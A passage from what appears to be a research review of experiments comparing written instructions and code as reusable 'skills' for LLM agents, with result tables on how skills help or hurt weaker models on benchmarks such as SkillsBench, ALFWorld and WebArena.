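| "Order every weightlifting bench in the cart" | 0.8, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| "Order the items in the cart" | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
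| "Work carefully" | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.00 |

The agent succeeded more often on tasks for which it retrieved high-utility skills. Success rates rose from 14.0% in the lowest-utility group to 24.5% in the highest with whole-task skills, and from 22.8% to 31.0% with subtask skills. To test whether the relationship was causal, the researchers split each library in half by utility and reran the same tasks with one half at a time. The high-utility half produced a higher success rate in all six comparisons, by between 0.9 and 5.2 percentage points.

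Text skills had higher utility than code skills on every benchmark, which may explain part of text's lead over code. One code skill, a function for the whole task of ordering weightlifting benches, kept that product's name as its default input. The utility score depends only on a skill's description and the task instructions, so a working function and a broken one with the same description would get the same score. Utility therefore doesn't measure how much of code's disadvantage came from code that did not work.

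### Code that can fall back on text

*SKILL.nb* (El Hattami, Chapados and Pal, 2026) describes a system that stores web procedures in notebooks that mix text and code. Steps start as text and gain a coded version alongside the text after enough successful runs support it. If the code later needs repeated repairs, the system returns the step to text.

Small programs called gates check details of the page, such as its address or the contents of a form, before and after each step. If the code fails its check, the agent follows the written procedure. If that fails too, the agent works from a short statement of the step's goal.

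The researchers compared versions of the system on 258 hard WebArena tasks, all with GPT-5.3-Codex:

| Version | Success rate | Tokens spent on upkeep per success | Working tasks broken by updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code with fallback to text | 38.4% | 36,000 | 3.3% |
| Text only | 33.3% | 57,000 | 8.8% |
| Code only | 31.0% | 42,000 | 14.7% |
| Code and text without gates | 32.6% | 45,000 | 18.6% |

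These rates correspond to 99, 86, 80 and 84 solved tasks. The confidence intervals overlap and each version ran through the tasks only once, so the six-task gap between text and code is weak evidence that text is better. The evidence for combining them is somewhat stronger, because the full system also cost less to maintain and broke fewer working tasks. The low score without gates suggests that a fallback helps only if something detects that the code has failed. Gates detect these failures, including silent errors that the model often misses.

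The same study gives a reason to doubt that text always adapts better than code. El Hattami and colleagues had agents learn skills on version 15 of GitLab, a website for software projects, and use them for the same 180 tasks on version 18, which had a different layout. The full system solved 111 tasks with its old skills and 110 when it started afresh. An agent using *Agent Workflow Memory* solved 62 with its old skills and 88 when it started afresh.

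The older method gives the model its routines as text, but those routines include details such as the identifiers of particular buttons. An instruction to click element 478 is no more adaptable than a program that clicks it. Written instructions still work when something changes only if they describe the goal of each step.

One result favors code far more strongly. In *Compile Away Uncertainty* (2026), DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash succeeded on 98.3% of simulated household tasks with a system that turns skills into programs. Without the component that writes the programs, it succeeded on 53.5% and used more than seven times as many tokens. But the system was designed around that component, so the comparison does not show how well the best text-based version would have done.

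### Written and executable models of a game

Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, compares text and code as ways for agents to store a world model, a description of how a game works. The agents played ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. A world model describes what actions do rather than how to complete a task, so it is not quite a skill.

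One agent had to keep a written description. A second also had to maintain a program that simulated the game and planned moves. A third received additional prompts to simplify its program, and a fourth also had ready-made templates and programs to verify its simulation. The verifier replayed every recorded move and checked that the simulation predicted each resulting screen exactly.

Scores out of 100 reflect how many levels an agent completed and how efficiently it did so compared with humans:

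| Model and reasoning effort | Text | Text and program | With simplification | With simplification and verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 |

The program alone raised the score in one setting and lowered it in three. Each agent played each of the 25 games only once, so chance may explain differences of this size. All four agents could write and run short programs at any time, so the comparison shows the value of having to keep a program rather than of being able to run code.

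Adding verification produced the highest score in every setting, but this change also added templates and a fixed structure, so the replay test may not account for all of the gain. The verification agent used 1.8 to 3.3 times as many tokens as the text agent. With the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol, the text agent scored 92.3 and 96.0 at two levels of effort, and the verification agent scored 99.0 and 98.8.

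### Why the results conflict

The studies differ in how they tested skills, how much each skill covered and whether the model ran the code or only read it:

| Study | Test before use | Size of the skill | Use of the code | Code minus text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 2024 | none | common routine | read | −0.3 points (steps) |
| Wang and colleagues, 2025 | code run on the original task, text untested | common routine | called | +4.1 points |
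| The same, shopping website only | both tested | common routine | called | +1.1 points |
| Feng and colleagues | code only had to load | whole task | read and called | −2.9 points |
| Feng and colleagues | code only had to load | subtask | read and called | −1.4 points |
| El Hattami and colleagues | gates and checks against past runs | steps of a procedure | called | −2.3 points |
| Rodionov | none required | whole game | read and called | −7.7 to +4.1 points |

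Code probably did better in 2025 mainly because it had been tested. The programs had each worked at least once on a real task, and text scored within 1.1 points of them when it had been tested the same way. Feng and colleagues stored skills even from tasks the model hadn't solved, and these made up 75% to 83% of their skills. They removed a function only if it failed to load or duplicated another. Jiang and colleagues list quality control as a weakness of libraries that agents write for themselves.

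Most of the text skills also came from unsolved tasks, but a mistake in code may do more harm. A model reading a written skill can notice a step that makes no sense and skip it, whereas a function runs that step before the model sees any result. None of these studies measured this difference. Applying the 2025 test to the 2026 skills in both forms would show how much of text's advantage remains.

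The size of the skills explains another part of the conflict. Functions like `search_product` do one small job, so they are most fairly compared with the subtask skills in the 2026 study. At that size, code raised success by 0.5 points instead of lowering it by 4.1. Size therefore explains why code lowered success in some conditions, but not why text still did better.

The 2026 study also put the full code of each retrieved function into the model's context, where irrelevant code could distract the model even if it never called the function. Scripts in a SKILL.md folder normally avoid this problem. The 2025 ablation suggests that showing a model code it can't call also causes problems, because the model may try to call it and fail.

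### Weak authors and weak users

In all five studies, the model that used a skill had either written it or worked from material it had produced itself. The author's strength therefore varied with the user's. Qwen3-4B, for example, solved none of the 417 AppWorld tasks with whole-task code, so every function in its library came from a failed attempt. Its result doesn't show how well it would do with working functions from a better programmer.

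In the made-up procedure with 20 steps, a correct script for 15 of the steps raised the weak model's chance of success from 12% to 56%. If the weak model has to write that script itself and gets each of the 15 steps right in code 90% of the time, the whole script is correct only 21% of the time. Without a test, the model's overall chance of success falls back to 12%, because it now makes mistakes when writing the code instead of when carrying out the steps.

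| Who writes the script | The weak model's chance of success |
|---|---|
| Nobody (the model follows the written skill) | 12% |
| The weak model, without a test | 12% |
| The weak model, with a perfect test and one attempt | 21% |
| The weak model, with a perfect test and up to ten attempts | 52% |
| A strong model, without a test | 48% |
| Any author, if the script is correct | 56% |

In the rows with a test, the model follows the written skill if no script passes. The strong model gets each step right 99% of the time, so its untested script is correct 86% of the time.

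With a perfect test and enough attempts, a weak model can write scripts about as well as a strong one, though this is optimistic because a model that fails once often fails again in the same way. Repeated attempts also require a reliable test. In the 2025 study Claude judged its own success, and a weaker model would presumably be a worse judge. When results are hard to check, a weak model has little chance of producing a reliable script and depends on a working one from somebody else.

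## Experiments that give written skills to weaker models

People or stronger models can also write skills for weak models. In experiments, several mid-level models with skills beat the strongest model without them. The weakest models usually gain less, and some do worse than they would without a skill.

### SkillsBench: 18 configurations with and without skills

SkillsBench has 87 tasks in fields from software to hydrology, which Li and colleagues selected from 400 proposed by 142 contributors. Each task has its own set of skills. Every skill had to apply to a class of problems, and automated checks rejected any that contained file names, constants or commands from the solution. The task instructions never mentioned the skills, so agents had to notice them on their own.

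Across 18 combinations of model and harness, skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every combination improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 percentage points. Fifteen of them used the same harness, OpenHands, which makes their models easier to compare. These are the averages when the 15 models are sorted by their pass rate without skills:

| Models in OpenHands | Without skills | With skills | Gain in points |
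|---|---|---|---|
| Five strongest | 42.8% | 55.1% | 12.3 |
| Five in the middle | 31.8% | 50.8% | 19.0 |
| Five weakest | 22.3% | 38.3% | 16.0 |

The models in the middle gained the most. Gains among the weakest five ranged from 23.2 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro to 4.1 for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which had the lowest score without skills.

Li and colleagues point out that MiniMax M2.7 with skills (34.9%) beat two stronger models without them, GLM 5.1 (32.7%) and MiniMax M3 (29.7%). Their results also show that GLM 5.1, Kimi K2.6 and MiniMax M3 scored 53% to 58% with skills, all above the best score without skills, which was GPT-5.5's 51.5%. Anyone can download the weights of these three models, so restricting access to GPT-5.5 would not have prevented people from getting this level of performance.

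Small models from the leading American companies did not catch up in the same way. GPT-5.4 Mini reached 41.4% with skills, about 10 points below GPT-5.5 without them. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite reached 20.1% with skills, compared with 33.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro without them.

If the passing score for the whole benchmark were 50%, only GPT-5.5 would pass in OpenHands without skills. With skills, eight models would pass, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, which scored 26.9% without them. Skills would therefore let much less capable models pass. But Gemini 3.5 Flash, which scored 41.1% without skills and 48.2% with them, would still fail, so a model's score without skills is only a rough guide to how well it uses them.

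The change can be much larger on single tasks. In one network intrusion detection task, all 54 runs failed without skills and 44 succeeded with them, so at least 15 of the 18 configurations solved it at least once. Even the strongest models lacked what the skill supplied, and most of the weaker ones could use it. Gains were largest in natural science, at 28.8 points, and smallest in software engineering (11.6) and mathematics (9.7). Li and colleagues think models already know more of the relevant procedures in those last two fields.

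Skills lowered the average pass rate on 13 of the 87 tasks, by up to 7.4 points. Some of these skills prescribed a method that was more elaborate than the task required, or replaced a better one that the model would have chosen on its own. Others led the agent to use software that it couldn't debug. Tasks whose skills had short or medium-length text gained about 20 points, while the five tasks with the longest text gained 0.7.

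Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite may have gained so little partly because it opened a task's skills in only 46% of its runs. It passed 30% of those runs and about 12% of the others. But the runs in which it opened a skill may have been on easier tasks, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 19 points in the same harness even though it opened skills in only 54% of its runs.

### Whether the gains came from instructions or scripts

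Some skills in SkillsBench include scripts and others don't, but the results aren't broken down by group. The best evidence on how they compare is Li and colleagues' review of the ten tasks with the largest gains, in which they looked for features that made the skills work.

For two of these tasks, replaying requests to a language model's cache and analyzing hedge funds' regulatory filings, they credit a ready-made script that has well-chosen default settings. For six others they credit information, such as where to find the right data, the exact file format the test required, or a rule a correct answer must satisfy. Pass rates with these six skills ranged from 56% to 82%.

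The cache task had the largest gain, from 1.9% to 94.4%. Only three of its 54 runs with the skill failed, so at least one of the two weakest configurations must have solved it. That is the result to expect if a script did the hard part. But the review covers only tasks with very large gains, and the skills credited for their information may also contain scripts, so it can't show which form helps weak models more.

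### Gains within families of models

*A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale* covers many more skills, but its tasks are easier and its scoring is less strict. Its researchers work for Tessl, which runs a skill registry. They took about 500 skills from that registry, had AI agents generate about 1,000 tasks from them and tested 19 models. They told each agent that the relevant skills were installed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the work out of 100 on how well it achieved the goal and followed the skill's instructions.

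The overall score combines the two grades and rose by 5.5 to 22.1 points. Some of this gain is built into the test. One skill, for example, requires a new command name instead of an older one, and a model without the skill loses points for using the old name. Goal completion is a better measure of whether a model can do something new:

| Model | Goal completion without skill | With skill | Gain | Gain in overall score |
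|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 92.0 | 96.5 | 4.5 | 13.9 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 85.3 | 93.4 | 8.1 | 18.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.3 | 97.5 | 4.2 | 16.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.3 | 93.0 | 7.7 | 19.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 88.3 | 95.6 | 7.3 | 18.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.3 | 94.7 | 6.4 | 16.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.0 | 95.6 | 6.6 | 18.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 79.3 | 84.7 | 5.4 | 13.0 |
| Nemotron 3 Super 120B | 66.0 | 66.0 | 0.0 | 8.2 |
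| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | 45.7 | 50.0 | 4.3 | 5.5 |

In the GPT and Claude families, the smaller model gained more, and GPT-5.4 nano with a skill scored higher than GPT-5.4 without one. But the larger models already scored above 90, so they had little room to improve. In the DeepSeek family, the smaller model gained slightly less, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite again gained less than Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Following more of a skill does not always help a model complete more of a task. Nemotron 3 Super's score for following instructions rose from 30.4 to 46.8, but its goal completion stayed at 66.0.

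### Skills that make weaker models worse

In *Skill Transfer*, Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026) chose skills that already worked for a strong model and gave them to weaker ones. The tasks came from three benchmarks: SpreadsheetBench (spreadsheet editing), OfficeQA (questions about historical U.S. Treasury bulletins) and DABench (data-analysis questions). The strong models, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-122B, improved with the skills by 1.3 to 8.5 points on every benchmark they attempted.

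The weaker models did worse with the original skill than with no skill in six of eight cases. Lan and colleagues then adapted the skills to each weaker model, which produced the last column:

| Weaker model and benchmark | No skill | Original skill | Adapted skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini, SpreadsheetBench | 15.5% | 25.5% | 48.5% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, OfficeQA | 17.1% | 8.6% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, DABench | 74.7% | 68.7% | 80.7% |
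| GPT-5.4 mini, SpreadsheetBench | 48.0% | 39.5% | 51.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, OfficeQA | 21.4% | 14.3% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, DABench | 77.3% | 81.3% | 86.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, SpreadsheetBench | 22.0% | 15.5% | 26.0% |
| Qwen3.5-2B, DABench | 19.3% | 7.3% | 22.0% |

The original skills were therefore amplifiers in most of these cases. Choosing skills that worked for the strong model makes this pattern more likely, but it doesn't explain why those skills made weaker models worse. Lan and colleagues suggest that skills leave out steps a strong model takes without being told, such as inspecting a file before editing it, and that a weaker model follows only the written steps.

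These skills included some code as well as text. The spreadsheet skill, which Anthropic wrote, has a script that recalculates formulas and lists errors. In one run, GPT-4.1 mini used this script as its check and then saved the file. The script had found no errors because it had found no formulas to check.

### Writing down what strong models do unprompted

To find the missing steps, Lan and colleagues have both models attempt the same 20 training tasks with the same skill. They keep only the tasks that the strong model solves within five attempts. An AI model then turns each pair of runs into two lists of steps. Every step gets one of six general roles (setup, execution, validation, recovery, output or other) and a short label for what it does, such as "output verification".

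A program lines up the two lists in order and calculates how far apart they are. Two matched steps cost 0 if their roles and labels both agree, 0.5 if only the roles agree, 0.75 if only the labels agree and 1 if neither does. A step with no partner also costs 1. The distance is then

distance = cost of the cheapest alignment / total number of steps in both lists

Suppose the strong model sets up, edits, validates and saves, and the weak model does the same without validating. Their two lists have seven steps in total, and validating is the only step without a match, so the distance is 1/7, or about 0.14.

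The distance doesn't show which step is the problem, so another AI model compares the runs in detail. It looks for steps the weak model leaves out, does badly or does in the wrong order, extra steps that fail, and skills the weak model should have opened. It groups similar problems across tasks and proposes a change for each, and a further model edits the skill. The weak model then tries the tasks again. After up to six rounds, the researchers keep the version that scored best on 30 other tasks.

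GPT-4.1 mini's poor checking of its spreadsheet work took more than one round of edits to address. An early edit to the spreadsheet skill had encouraged the model to recalculate the workbook after each change. It did so, but often checked nothing afterward, or looked at a single cell that proved nothing. In one run it only listed the output file, which showed that the file existed but not that its contents were correct. The next proposed edit told the model to reopen the workbook twice, once to check the formulas and once to check the values. It had to look at the cells named in the task, the first and last edited rows, one row in between and one that should not have changed.

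#### How far the adapted skills close the gap

The adapted skill was best or tied for best in all eight cases, but by far the largest gain over no skill was GPT-4.1 mini's rise from 15.5% to 48.5% on SpreadsheetBench. The other seven gains averaged 5 points. On OfficeQA, GPT-4.1 mini's gain was one more correct answer out of 70.

In one of eight cases, a weaker model with an adapted skill outscored its stronger counterpart working without skills. GPT-5.4 mini scored 86.0% on DABench, compared with 82.0% for GPT-5.4. In the other seven cases, the adapted skill improved the weaker model, but not to the stronger model's level.

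The strong model also benefited from the extra detail. With the spreadsheet skill adapted for GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-5.4 rose from 59.0% without any skill to 81.3%, while GPT-5.4 mini rose only from 48.0% to 51.5%. The gap between them grew from 11 points to almost 30. A skill can therefore let a weaker model pass where it previously failed, here if the passing score is between 48% and 51.5%, and still help the strong model much more.

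The strong model's example helped in writing the skill. EvoSkill, an earlier method that revises a skill using only the weak model's own failures, brought GPT-4.1 mini to 36.5% on SpreadsheetBench, 12 points below its score with the adapted skill. The added steps also helped on a related benchmark of questions about tables, where GPT-4.1 mini scored 69.2% with the adapted spreadsheet skill and 44.4% with the original.

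Missing steps don't explain every failure. In four of the six cases where the original skill lowered the pass rate, the distance to the strong model's procedure also shrank, which means the weaker models were copying the outline of that procedure more closely.

Lan and colleagues say that the method needs a strong model that can already solve some of the tasks, and that it works mainly when the weak model fails because it skips or misorders steps. If the weak model can't perform a step at all, describing that step more fully is unlikely to help. The strong model is needed only while the skill is being adapted, and after that the skill is a file that anyone can copy.

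### Finding the right skill among 34,198

All the results so far depend on somebody having picked suitable skills. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* removes this help in stages, using 84 SkillsBench tasks and a collection of 34,198 public skills:

| Skills available | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right skills, with an order to load them all | 55.4% | 38.5% | 41.2% |
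| The right skills, with the agent free to ignore them | 51.2% | 38.9% | 31.6% |
| Five skills found by searching a collection that includes the right ones | 40.1% | 33.5% | 26.7% |
| Five skills found by searching a collection without the right ones | 38.4% | 19.8% | 19.7% |
| None | 35.4% | 21.8% | 20.5% |

When the researchers told the agents to load the right skills, all three models gained between 17 and 21 points. Kimi and Qwen then did better than Claude did without skills, so the skills made up for the difference in ability. When the agents had only skills written for other purposes, Claude still gained 3 points, but the two weaker models fell below their starting scores. These drops are small, about five of 252 runs for Kimi and two of 252 for Qwen, so they are better evidence that the benefit disappeared than that the skills did harm.

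Agents lost much of the benefit of skills even when they didn't have to search for them. Claude was given the right skills but loaded all of them in only 49% of runs. When other skills were added to make a total of five, this fell to 31% and its pass rate fell to 43.5%. Kimi loaded skills much more often, but this didn't raise its score.

Searching for skills caused further losses. The best method, which let Claude try several queries and inspect the results, placed 65.5% of the right skills among the top five. A single query based on meaning found 47.0%, and keyword searches found 26.6%. *SkillNet* (2026) also reports that agents did worse with a library of over 2,000 skills than with the correct skills alone, especially on hard tasks.

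Weaker models may also be worse at ignoring skills that don't fit. When the right skills were missing, Claude opened a skill in 16% of runs, Kimi in 38% and Qwen in 55%. But each model ran in a different harness, and the harness also affects how often agents open skills.

Strong models can still do well when they have many unneeded skills to choose from. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Agent Skills*, gave GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro between 5 and 100 skills. As the number grew, the share of opened skills that were the right ones fell from 29.6% to 3.3%, but the success rate rose from 36.4% to 39.3%. The agents usually still opened the right skill, along with many others, some of which were related enough to be useful. The experiment did not include weak models.

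Rewriting the skills they find can help agents recover some of their lost performance. In the 34,198-skill study, the agent first attempted the task and judged its own work, then combined the useful parts of the skills into new ones. Claude's score rose from 40.1% to 48.2% and Qwen's from 26.7% to 30.8%, but Kimi's fell from 33.5% to 26.7%. Some of the gain may come from attempting the task first. When the search had excluded the right skills, rewriting changed scores by no more than 3.3 points because the skills found contained less useful material.

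*SkillBuffBench* (Dong, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes results with hand-picked skills as an upper bound on what an agent achieves in ordinary use, where it has to choose from whatever is installed. That is fair for an office assistant with a large library, but less so when a person downloads a skill for one particular task, because that person can order the agent to load it. The first row of the table is therefore a better guide than the fourth to the spread of a dangerous procedure.

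### Facts or order

Whether a skill can make up for missing ability depends partly on what the skill contains. Jiang, Huang and colleagues studied this by giving two strong models, GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro, either a cleaned-up record of the models' earlier attempts at a task or a skill distilled from those attempts. The models succeeded in 61.9% of runs with the skill, 59.1% with neither and 55.9% with the record.

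An AI judge then compared 528 matched sets of runs to decide what each skill had contributed. It judged that the skill had provided a usable order of work, such as which setup steps to run and what to check along the way, in 65.7% of cases, and a fact the model lacked in only 4.5%.

The low figure for facts partly results from the experiment's design. The skills came from attempts by the same kinds of model that later used them, so they could contain little that those models hadn't already known or discovered. Skills written by experts can contain much more. In SkillsBench, agents asked to find flood risks from river data succeeded in 1.9% of runs without a skill, and often chose an unsuitable statistical method. With a skill that named the standard method and the software functions for it, they succeeded in 68.5% of runs. Such a fact can help a weak model as much as a strong one, if the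 weak model can apply it.

The order of work prevented some kinds of mistake better than others. Software setup failures fell from 5.3% of runs without skills to 0.2% with them, and wrongly formatted output fell from 7.4% to 3.2%. Errors in the logic of an algorithm fell only from 8.3% to 7.4%, and cases where the agent inspected its code but never ran it fell only from 12.5% to 11.7%.

Skills also introduced a new kind of failure, in which the agent ignored sound guidance or applied it where it didn't fit. This happened in 10.0% of runs with a skill. The models were strong, so the rate may well be higher for weak ones. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (2026) cites a similar problem in a benchmark of software projects, where skills brought limited gains and did harm when they conflicted with the rest of the project.

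### When written skills substitute and when they amplify

A simple calculation shows why models in the middle can gain most. Suppose a task requires knowledge that the skill contains and the ability to act on it, and that the two are independent. Without the skill, a model succeeds only if it has both. With the skill, it needs only the ability. These are made-up figures for three models:

| Model | Has the knowledge | Can act on it | Success without skill | With skill | Gain in points |
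|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 50% | 30% | 15% | 30% | 15 |
| Middling | 50% | 60% | 30% | 60% | 30 |
| Strong | 80% | 80% | 64% | 80% | 16 |

The strong model gains little because it already has most of the knowledge, and the weak model gains little because it can't use what it is given. If the passing score is 50%, the skill lets the middling model pass where only the strong model did before, but the weak model still fails. The skill is an amplifier when one compares the weak and middling models, because it widens the gap between them, and a substitute when one compares the middling and strong models, because it narrows the gap.

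In this calculation, a skill can also do harm. If long or incomplete instructions reduce the weak model's ability to act from 30% to 12%, its success rate falls from 15% without the skill to 12% with it. Something like this may have happened to Qwen3.5-2B on DABench, where the original skill cut its score from 19.3% to 7.3%.

Written skills are most likely to substitute for ability when the model fails for lack of a specific fact or step, the text states it outright, and somebody has already chosen the right skill. They tend to amplify the ability a model already has when the text relies on the reader's judgment, or when the agent has to work out which skills to trust. An author can improve the first kind of text by watching a strong model work, as Lan and colleagues did, but adding text also gives the weaker model more to keep track of while it works. Their adapted spreadsheet skill for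 GPT-5.4 mini contains single paragraphs hundreds of words long, full of rules and exceptions, and the model scored only 3.5 points higher with it than with no skill.

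## Experiments in which a strong model writes the program and a weaker model runs it

A script can handle steps that a weak model would have to do itself if it followed a written procedure, but weak models often write scripts that don't work. Since 2023, several research groups have therefore had a strong model write and test the program and a weaker model only run it. Weak models have matched strong ones this way on tasks where the program handles nearly all of the task. On other tasks, the gains are smaller or harder to interpret.

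### GPT-4 as toolmaker for GPT-3.5

In *Large Language Models as Tool Makers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write a Python function for each of six kinds of reasoning problem. GPT-4 was given three solved examples, wrote a function that solved them, and tested it by turning three more examples into function calls. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much cheaper model, received the function and these sample calls, and had to turn each new question into a similar call.

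To sort words, the model only has to copy them into a list. For a puzzle about the order of five objects, it has to translate every clue into a condition, and the program then tries all possible orders.

| Task | GPT-3.5 alone | GPT-3.5 with program | GPT-4 alone | davinci with program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering five objects from clues | 66.4% | 79.7% | 88.8% | 11.6% |
| Tracking objects that people swap | 61.6% | 99.6% | 100.0% | 62.1% |
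| Closing open brackets | 20.4% | 92.2% | 63.6% | 16.4% |
| Sorting words | 59.2% | 98.3% | 90.9% | 26.6% |
| Remainder problems | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 99.6% |
| Finding a common meeting time | 18.9% | 100.0% | 55.6% | 62.9% |

With the programs, GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 working alone on four of the six tasks and nearly equaled it on a fifth. GPT-3.5 reached 90% on none of the tasks alone and on five with the programs. On the sixth, an ordering puzzle, it still scored 9 points below GPT-4. Calling the program takes the most interpretation on that task.

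The last column shows that a model needs some minimum ability even to call a program. Given a program that sorts correctly, davinci, an older GPT-3 model, got only 26.6% of the sorting problems right, and ada, the smallest GPT-3 model, got 0.9%. These models had no training in following instructions or calling tools, so today's small models should do much better.

GPT-3.5 could not have written all of these programs itself. On three of the tasks, none of its five attempts at each produced a function that passed the tests, while GPT-4 succeeded in three or four of five. On the two hardest, GPT-3.5's functions mostly failed because they worked only for the examples it had been given.

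Cai and colleagues also gave GPT-3.5 samples of GPT-4's written reasoning instead of its code. GPT-3.5 then solved 36.8% of the ordering puzzles and 63.2% of the tracking problems, far fewer than with the programs. The samples were worked solutions rather than a procedure, and good written instructions might have helped more.

### Tool libraries for small models and web agents

Qiu, Juan and colleagues (2025) applied the same division of labor to agents in *AgentDistill*. A strong model, such as Claude Sonnet 4, wrote Python tools while solving training tasks. The researchers kept only tools from correct solutions. A strong model then rewrote them for general use, with up to three adjustable settings each, and merged tools that did similar jobs.

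Three weaker models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B) received the whole collection without further training, and all three improved. The tests were the Game of 24, in which a player makes 24 from four numbers by arithmetic, and questions about medical images. Qiu and colleagues describe the results as comparable to those of a GPT-4o agent with ready-made tools. The Game of 24 suits this method unusually well because a short program can try every combination.

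*SkillWeaver* (2025) describes web agents that practice tasks on a website, turn successful attempts into Python functions and debug them. Weaker agents improved by 40% to 130% when they used functions written by stronger agents. A gain of 130% has to be relative, and could mean that the success rate rose from 10% to 23%, in which case the agent would still fail most tasks.

### SKILL-DISCO: five programs for household tasks

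The clearest case of a weak model catching up comes from Guo, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *SKILL-DISCO*. Their system starts from records of successful attempts at training tasks. GPT-4o turns these records into a library of Python functions in five stages:

1. It rewrites each record as a program, with loops in place of repeated actions and variables in place of names like "drawer 2".
2. It splits each program into pieces that each achieve one subgoal, such as finding an object.
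3. It groups pieces from different records that follow the same pattern and merges each group into one skill.
4. It specifies each skill's inputs, outputs and effects.
5. It writes the code and tests it on tasks it has not used so far. The system discards code that keeps failing.

One test used ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. The system produced just five functions from 200 training tasks. The most widely applicable one needs only a list of places and the name of an object from the model. It goes to each place, opens it if it is closed, and stops when it finds the object. A single call to one of the library's functions could replace as many as 33 actions.

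Guo and colleagues gave the same library to six models and tested them on 134 new tasks. They did the same with a library of 20 functions for WebArena, the benchmark of simulated websites, using half of its 812 tasks to build the library and the other half as the test:

| Model | ALFWorld: no library | With library | WebArena: no library | With library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 61.2% | 91.0% | 10.1% | 18.7% |
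| Qwen3.5-9B | 54.5% | 98.5% | 21.2% | 23.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.6% | 94.8% | 18.0% | 18.0% |
| GPT-4o | 96.3% | 99.3% | 23.9% | 29.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 91.8% | 98.5% | 32.5% | 33.7% |
| GPT-5-chat | 91.0% | 98.5% | 32.5% | 37.0% |

On ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B with the library completed only three more tasks than GPT-4o, which wrote the library, completed without it. The two were about equal, but Qwen3.5-9B cost about a thirtieth as much per task. At a passing score of 95%, only GPT-4o would pass without the library. With it, Qwen3.5-9B and both GPT-5 models would pass too, so the library lowered the capability floor from GPT-4o to Qwen3.5-9B. At a passing score of 90%, it would lower the floor to the 4-billion-parameter model.

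The gains on WebArena were much smaller, and GPT-4o-mini gained nothing. GPT-4o's use of the two libraries suggests this was because the web agents still had to do most steps themselves. On ALFWorld's household tasks, GPT-4o called a function in 2.6 of its 3.2 turns per task, and each call replaced 5.6 actions on average. On WebArena it did so in only 1.0 of 5.1 turns, and each call replaced 2.8 actions. The calls also failed with an error 21.5% of the time on WebArena and never on ALFWorld.

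Guo and colleagues limit their claims to settings like ALFWorld, where the number of situations is finite and an action always has the same result in the same situation. They expect no benefit for tasks such as reading comprehension or writing.

GPT-4o was the only model tested with both code and text versions of the skills. It solved 129 of the 134 household tasks with no library, 130 with the skills written as text and 133 with the skills written as code. The text version also needed more than twice as many input tokens as the code. GPT-4o had almost no room to improve, so these results are little evidence about weaker models. The same comparison on Qwen3.5-9B, which failed 61 of the tasks without help, would show how much of its improvement required code.

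### SIGIL: compiling a written skill

*SIGIL* (Dantanarayana, Kashmira and colleagues, 2026) starts from an ordinary written skill rather than the records of past successes that SKILL-DISCO needs. A strong model turns the skill into a program. This is skill compilation in the full sense, because the program controls the whole procedure and calls the weaker model only where the skill requires judgment.

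One of their examples is a public skill for complying with HIPAA, the American law on the privacy of health data. Before software sends patient data to another company, someone has to check that the company has signed a contract to protect it. SIGIL sorts the steps of such a skill into three kinds:

| Kind of step | How the program handles it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Executable | runs an existing tool or script | looking up whether the company has signed the contract |
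| Semantic | asks the model for one specific result | deciding whether the input contains patient data |
| Delegated | lets an agent work out the details within set limits | reviewing summaries that could affect treatment |

The program enforces the order of the steps. If the model classifies the input as containing patient data, the program cannot send the input until the lookup finds a valid contract. A model following the written skill might skip this check even though the skill includes the rule. But if the model wrongly classifies the input as containing no patient data, the program runs the wrong branch.

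#### How the compiler works

First, the strong model lists the skill's requirements. For each one, it records the source passage, whether the skill requires, permits or forbids the action, and under what conditions. A second check compares the list with the skill to find omissions.

The strong model then arranges the requirements into a kind of flowchart, using 13 basic operations. For example, "select" has a model choose among given options, "observe" gets information from an outside source, and "branch" picks the next step based on an earlier result. SIGIL checks that each operation has the inputs and tools it needs and that every requirement appears in the flowchart. It fixes simple errors itself and returns the rest to the strong model.

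Finally, fixed rules translate the flowchart into a program, without using a model. But the checks can't guarantee that the strong model understood the skill correctly, so a misreading can end up in the program.

#### Following the procedure

Dantanarayana and colleagues tested 11 public skills for work such as security audits, privacy compliance and clinical reports. They measured adherence, the share of a skill's required steps that an agent carries out in the required order. Each skill had three tasks, and each model attempted every task three times.

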